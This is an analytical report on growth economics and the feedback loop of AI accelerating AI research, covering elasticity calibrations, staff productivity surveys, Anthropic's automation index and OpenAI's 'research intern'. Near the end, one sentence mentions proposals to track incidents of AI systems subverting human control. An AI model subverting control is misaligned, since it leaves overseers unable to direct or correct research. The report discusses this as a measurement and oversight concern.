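The evidence for a low σ is suggestive. Information technology has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% of the American economy since 1985, because computer prices fell quickly as computers spread. If σ were above 1, that share should have grown as the technology got cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a higher range, 0.45 to 0.87, but those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. Part of that substitution comes from firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between tasks could well be lower.

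### How long would the bottlenecks last?

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. To estimate how quickly machines had taken over work in the past, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when each was automated. This measurement, which they call "heroic", suggested that machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. From these figures they concluded that machines have been improving at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

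In their first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. The results for the first 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the American average, so its dates shouldn't be read as a forecast. In May, Jones presented a newer version in which growth reaches 13%, and he summarized it by saying that growth could explode, but slowly.

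In this model, Φ (phi) measures the strength of the feedback, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get 2.06 for the computer scenario. With that value, a simplified equation that they describe as a rough approximation reaches infinity in 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full simulation.

For the historical scenario Φ is 0.95, so growth doesn't explode. But it does eventually reach

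0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19% a year

where 1% is population growth. The reassuring figures for this century come from how slowly the economy approaches that rate. The long-run rate is also very sensitive to small errors. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ a second way, directly from past automation, and get about 0.98, which would imply long-run growth of more than 40%.

The managing editor's conclusion that growth effects will be modest "for a decade or two" therefore follows from only one of the two scenarios. Jones and Tonetti regard both scenarios as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

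### The assumption that separates them

Jones agrees with Erdil and Besiroglu more than their conclusions suggest. Jones and Tonetti put the returns to research at one-third, almost the same as the 0.32 in the increasing-returns argument. In both frameworks, full automation makes growth explode.

The review articles differ over whether people remain essential to production while AI spreads. The increasing-returns argument applies once AI can replace labour in practically every task, because investment can then increase every important input. In Jones's account, people keep some essential tasks for decades, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a patient with dementia at night. If half of production still depends on people, κ is 0.5 and r + κ is 0.82, so there is no explosion. With a low σ, κ also tends to fall as machines become plentiful, unless automation spreads fast enough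 to offset this.

The elasticity determines how much the remaining human tasks matter, so it becomes irrelevant once no such tasks are left. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this argument against Jones and Tonetti. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so the data can't show whether recent AI has broken the old pattern. But the blogger's main evidence is AI's rapid progress on computer tasks, and the blogger assumes that physical work will follow the same trend.

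Faster AI progress might not settle the dispute. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, less about how soon it would arrive. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to their different views on weak links.

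### What the reviews leave out

Cunningham and colleagues find that the reviews by Trammell and Korinek and by Jones largely set aside the distinction between narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The distinction matters because in a software intelligence explosion, one industry races ahead of the rest. Jones and Tonetti's simulation can't produce such an explosion because it has a single stock of ideas and a single process of automation for both goods and research, so AI can't take over AI research decades before it takes over nursing. The innovation-network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues does separate the sectors, but its headline calculation leaves out the weak links that Jones emphasises.

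Jones and Tonetti also keep the set of tasks fixed in their simulation. They treat an invention as a new way to do something people have always done, because adding a new essential task to an economy of weak links could reduce output.

Output also doesn't measure everything AI changes. Conversable Economist suggests that medical research might give people decades more of healthy life, which could matter more than growth. Jones warns that weak links can cause AI's harms to arrive before its benefits. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering adds little to GDP while people still do most other work, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

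## Is the feedback loop strong enough today?

AI already speeds up AI research, but probably not by enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively concluded this in September 2026 after putting public data into a simple model of the feedback loop. Even if AI made a laboratory work twice as fast as it did a year ago, progress might not keep accelerating on its own, because that depends on how much extra speed each further improvement in AI brings.

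### Three elasticities

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give each of these links an elasticity. Progress accelerates if the product of the three is above 1:

returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute in a single quantity. This assumes that AI research has the same diminishing returns as human research, so that data from the years when people did all the research still apply.

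Cunningham and colleagues set the first elasticity, the returns to research (r), to 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They calculate the growth of effort by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of research spending. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives r exactly only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, so the method would become unreliable just as an acceleration began.

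The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across AI models, ten times as much training compute is associated with a score about 15 points higher, and the paper assumes that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Its equation uses natural logarithms, so the elasticity is 6.5.

Nobody has measured how much research effort responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues therefore left this elasticity, ε, as the unknown and solved for the value that an acceleration needs:

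1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε > 0.15

If r is 1, one more ECI point has to add about 15% to research effort for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency to take no longer than the last. This is because research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and 15% per point, compounded over 4.5 points, doubles research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

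For a rough idea of the actual figure, they went back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point:

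ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

To average 15% a point, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

The two halves of this calculation don't quite match, because the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But a fourfold gain would reach the threshold only if the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were nine points or fewer, rather than 16. Two of the economists, Cunningham and Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and described it as a first draft. They said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

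### Would faster algorithms reverse the verdict?

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency may be the least reliable number in the calibration. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also list other estimates, as high as tenfold a year. The table shows their calculation redone with four of these estimates, keeping the assumption that research effort triples every year.

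| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Returns to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 3-fold |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% reported in the survey, which earlier implied that the loop was too weak, is above this threshold and so implies that the loop is strong enough.

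However, the tenfold estimate fits badly with the rest of the calibration. The largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also grows tenfold, effective compute grows about 45-fold, and the leading ECI score should rise by about 25 points a year. It has risen by about 15. A threefold yearly efficiency gain predicts about 17 points, which is much closer. The tenfold estimate fits the observed rise only if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9 points instead of 15, which raises the threshold again, to about 12%.

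This check is inconclusive because developers have disclosed little about their training compute since 2024. If training runs had stopped growing, a tenfold gain in efficiency would account for all 15 points, and the 7% threshold would still hold.

Research effort may also have grown faster than the calibration assumes. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for internal AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months. If such AI labour made up 5% of research spending over that period and grew at the same pace, total effort grew about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Even with the tenfold estimate for algorithms, the threshold would then be 10%, just above the reported gain.

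The highest estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore not enough by itself to reverse the conclusion. Training compute must also have grown much more slowly than it used to, research effort must not have grown much faster than threefold a year, and the estimate of a fourfold uplift must be nearly right.

### What does a fourfold uplift measure?

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

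They also cite a METR survey from May in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, that is 2–4% a point, well below every threshold in the table. Some of the difference between the surveys may be real, since Anthropic's researchers had early access to a stronger model and more practice with such tools.

Even an accurate survey answer would overstate the effect on research effort, because researchers also need computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is also labour's weight in research effort, making every researcher four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. Researchers would have to become 34 times as productive to reach even the 7% threshold. This adjustment could be too harsh, since AI that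 picks better experiments also gets more out of the same chips. But it is large enough that the survey provides little evidence that AI had crossed the threshold by spring 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate ε that doesn't rely on people judging their own productivity. It multiplies AI labour's share of research spending by how much an extra ECI point raises the value of each unit of that labour. Older data on how developers can trade training compute against inference compute suggest that one point is worth as much as running 15–30% more AI workers. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one more point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. To reach 15%, it would have to spend at least half the budget on them.

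The laboratories have published almost nothing about this share, though OpenAI has given a hint. According to Gear Live (2026), by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 for the median user and more than $1.75 million for each user in the top tenth. These figures may reflect the prices customers pay rather than OpenAI's cost of producing the tokens. Still, AI labour may no longer be the negligible expense assumed in the calibration.

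### Is the loop getting stronger?

Averaging since February 2025 could hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect ε to rise as AI improves, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The jump in Anthropic's self-reported uplift from 1.25 to 4 in seven months also suggests a rapid rise. If the ECI rose at its usual 15 points a year in between, the gain was about 13% a point, not far below the original threshold. (Adjusting for labour's one-third share lowers this to about 4%.)

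METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is better evidence than a survey. But even the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project attributed to AI averages only about 3% for each of the 16 points.

Recent months look different if AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May, a possibility the AI Futures Project also considered. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 times over half a year, or about 7.5 ECI points, is a gain of just under 5% per point. But AI mainly speeds up work on algorithms, which account for only about half of ordinary progress. If all the acceleration came from that half, algorithmic progress went from 1.4 to 2.4 times its normal speed, a gain of about 7% per point. Allowing for duplicated work, with λ at Davidson's default of 0.7, raises the figure to about 10%.

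Each of these adjustments is debatable, and METR's own range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times. Still, the result is closer to the threshold than the average since 2025, and it supports Chan and colleagues' view that automation hadn't reached the threshold but newer systems were probably approaching it.

Ramez Naam's comparison of test scores with labs' internal data suggests the opposite. If AI handles much longer tasks in tests than in the labs' everyday work, a higher ECI score adds less to research effort than it seems to. The scores could even accelerate while ε falls.

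### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published more data than its rivals on the share of its research that AI does. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

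Some of the extra code also comes from projects that nobody would otherwise have started. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on these fixes, so the estimate doesn't mean that they brought the next model four years closer.

Faster coding has also created a new bottleneck, because Anthropic's people can't review code as quickly as AI writes it.

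In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to measure AI's part in the company's whole research and development process. It runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

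A fairly modest improvement in AI can cause a jump like this. The 26% includes tasks at AL4 but none at AL3, so if many tasks are just below AL4, slightly better AI can bring all of them into the count.

The 26% figure doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the tasks entirely by itself, research would increase by a factor of 1.35 to 2.5 under Davidson's automation formula. Supervision would reduce that gain, and AI's help with the other tasks would add to it. The staff reported a larger, fourfold gain, but the two estimates may be consistent because the formula leaves out what AI adds at AL3.

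Outsiders can't examine the index in detail. Tadepalli wanted to use it in his own model in October, but Anthropic had published only total shares, not its list of 378 kinds of task or their ratings. The index weights each kind of task by the staff time spent on it. If Anthropic updates those weights, tasks that AI takes over will count for less because people spend less time on them, and the index will understate how much AI does.

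AI's ability to decide what to research is harder to measure than how much code it writes. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It judged Mythos Preview's idea better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

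AI has done better when people chose the problem. In April, Anthropic asked a group of AI agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Two researchers had spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had written the scoring rules, and their method didn't carry over well to full-size models.

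### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

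Gear Live pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measuring. The definition also doesn't require the intern to speed up research, so an intern could meet it even if checking its work took researchers as long as doing the work themselves.

The data OpenAI released with the announcement are more informative. Its agents did about 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. A day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's, so this doesn't mean that research went four times as fast. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that high-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work. They mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and monitored experiments. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

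Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person reached a record in August. This is closer to a measure of research output, but OpenAI also had much more computing power by then, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the agents. Another problem with the success rates, noticed by The Rundown AI, is that OpenAI's charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the true success rate is lower than the published one.

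### Growth spurts

Neither company's data show whether a faster pace would last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model development than with others. This could produce a "growth spurt", a temporary acceleration that stops when the parts that AI helps less with become the bottleneck.

Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, so training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises that figure only to 1.98, and it can never reach more than 2. The condition for acceleration may hold at first, because the early gains are large and each one helps to produce the next, but it later fails even if AI keeps improving that one process at the same rate.

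Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Code that engineers have already spent years improving won't become 52 times as fast.

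AI probably helps most where answers are easy to check. Testing whether a program runs faster takes little time, but testing whether a new architecture works at full scale may require a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want to know which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

An acceleration could also last but stay confined to the narrow abilities that improve algorithms. The broad abilities that raise economic output would also accelerate only if improvements in algorithms kept carrying over to them.

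Algorithmic efficiency can accelerate even when broad abilities don't. Suppose the feedback through narrow abilities has a total strength of 1.2, which is enough for efficiency to accelerate. Suppose also that each 1% gain in efficiency makes broad abilities 0.3% less responsive to the next gain, perhaps because they depend on data that AI can't generate. Cunningham and colleagues subtract this effect from the total, which gives 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, too low for broad abilities to accelerate.

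In practice, an acceleration in easily checked work would extend beyond AI research to much of mathematics and programming, and it could produce useful discoveries in fields such as computational chemistry. Other work might hardly change. But a narrow system might find an algorithm that lets AI learn from very few examples while in use, and broad abilities could then catch up quickly.

The calibration uses the ECI, which combines many benchmarks, and benchmarks tend to test tasks whose answers are easy to check. A rise in the index might therefore overstate progress in broad abilities, and also in research ability if research depends on judgement that the benchmarks don't test.

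### What forecasters expected

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, Cunningham and colleagues report a pilot study from August 2025, before most of this evidence existed. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 8%.

A threefold acceleration is more than the doubling METR reported at Anthropic 15 months later, but it is at the top of METR's range. METR's estimate also covers only one company, and how much of the doubling came from AI is partly a guess. So the forecasts haven't been shown to be wrong, though the superforecasters' 8% now looks low.

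In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He was forecasting automation, which doesn't guarantee that AI progress will accelerate.

### What should laboratories measure?

Cunningham and colleagues listed data that AI companies could collect and, in their view, feasibly publish. The most important items correspond to the elasticities in their condition.

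| What is uncertain | What companies could publish |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Training compute for models released since 2024, and efficiency at several sizes of training run |
| Growth of research effort | Yearly spending on researchers, experimental compute and inference compute, with an index of their prices |
| Response of capability to efficiency | Results that separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute |
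| Response of effort to capability | Randomised trials of how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model |

Companies would have to build the price index themselves, because an ordinary one doesn't fit AI research. Computation gets cheaper quickly and wages don't, so the same rise in spending can buy very different amounts of research effort depending on whether it goes to computation or staff.

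For the calibration, the trials would also have to compare a better model with a worse one, whereas most existing studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. A difference of one ECI point would be hard to detect, so a company could compare models five points apart. At the 15% threshold, the better model would have to more than double total research effort, which should be visible even in a fairly small trial.

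*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that don't depend on a particular model of growth. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. This share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, although it also rises when a company simply runs larger experiments. Another is how researchers divide their time, which would show whether they have moved from writing code to reviewing it. The paper also proposes tracking incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, because an acceleration is more dangerous if people can no longer oversee the research.

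Epoch AI, whose scale Anthropic used for its index, has published a list of more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are its researchers' judgements, and Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt. But unlike Anthropic's index, the list includes the individual tasks, so others can dispute particular ratings. If several companies rated themselves on the same public list, their figures would be comparable.

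Anthropic plans to update its measurements regularly and to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. Its September figures include a breakdown of computation, but not the one the calibration needs. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic considers this an imperfect measure of its attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time but little computation. The figure also doesn't separate the computation used for experiments from the computation used to run AI researchers.

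Voluntary reports have a weakness, since each company chooses what to count and when to stop. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that there isn't enough evidence to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that the existing evidence comes almost entirely from patchy voluntary releases. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider making standard reports compulsory. Current rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report.

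Tadepalli's results suggest that if companies could be persuaded to release only one set of figures, it should be the growth of algorithmic efficiency. In his simulations, a software intelligence explosion never happened when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, and happened 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Companies may worry that publishing these figures would help their competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's report. They could instead give the figures to governments and outside auditors, as Chan and colleagues propose.
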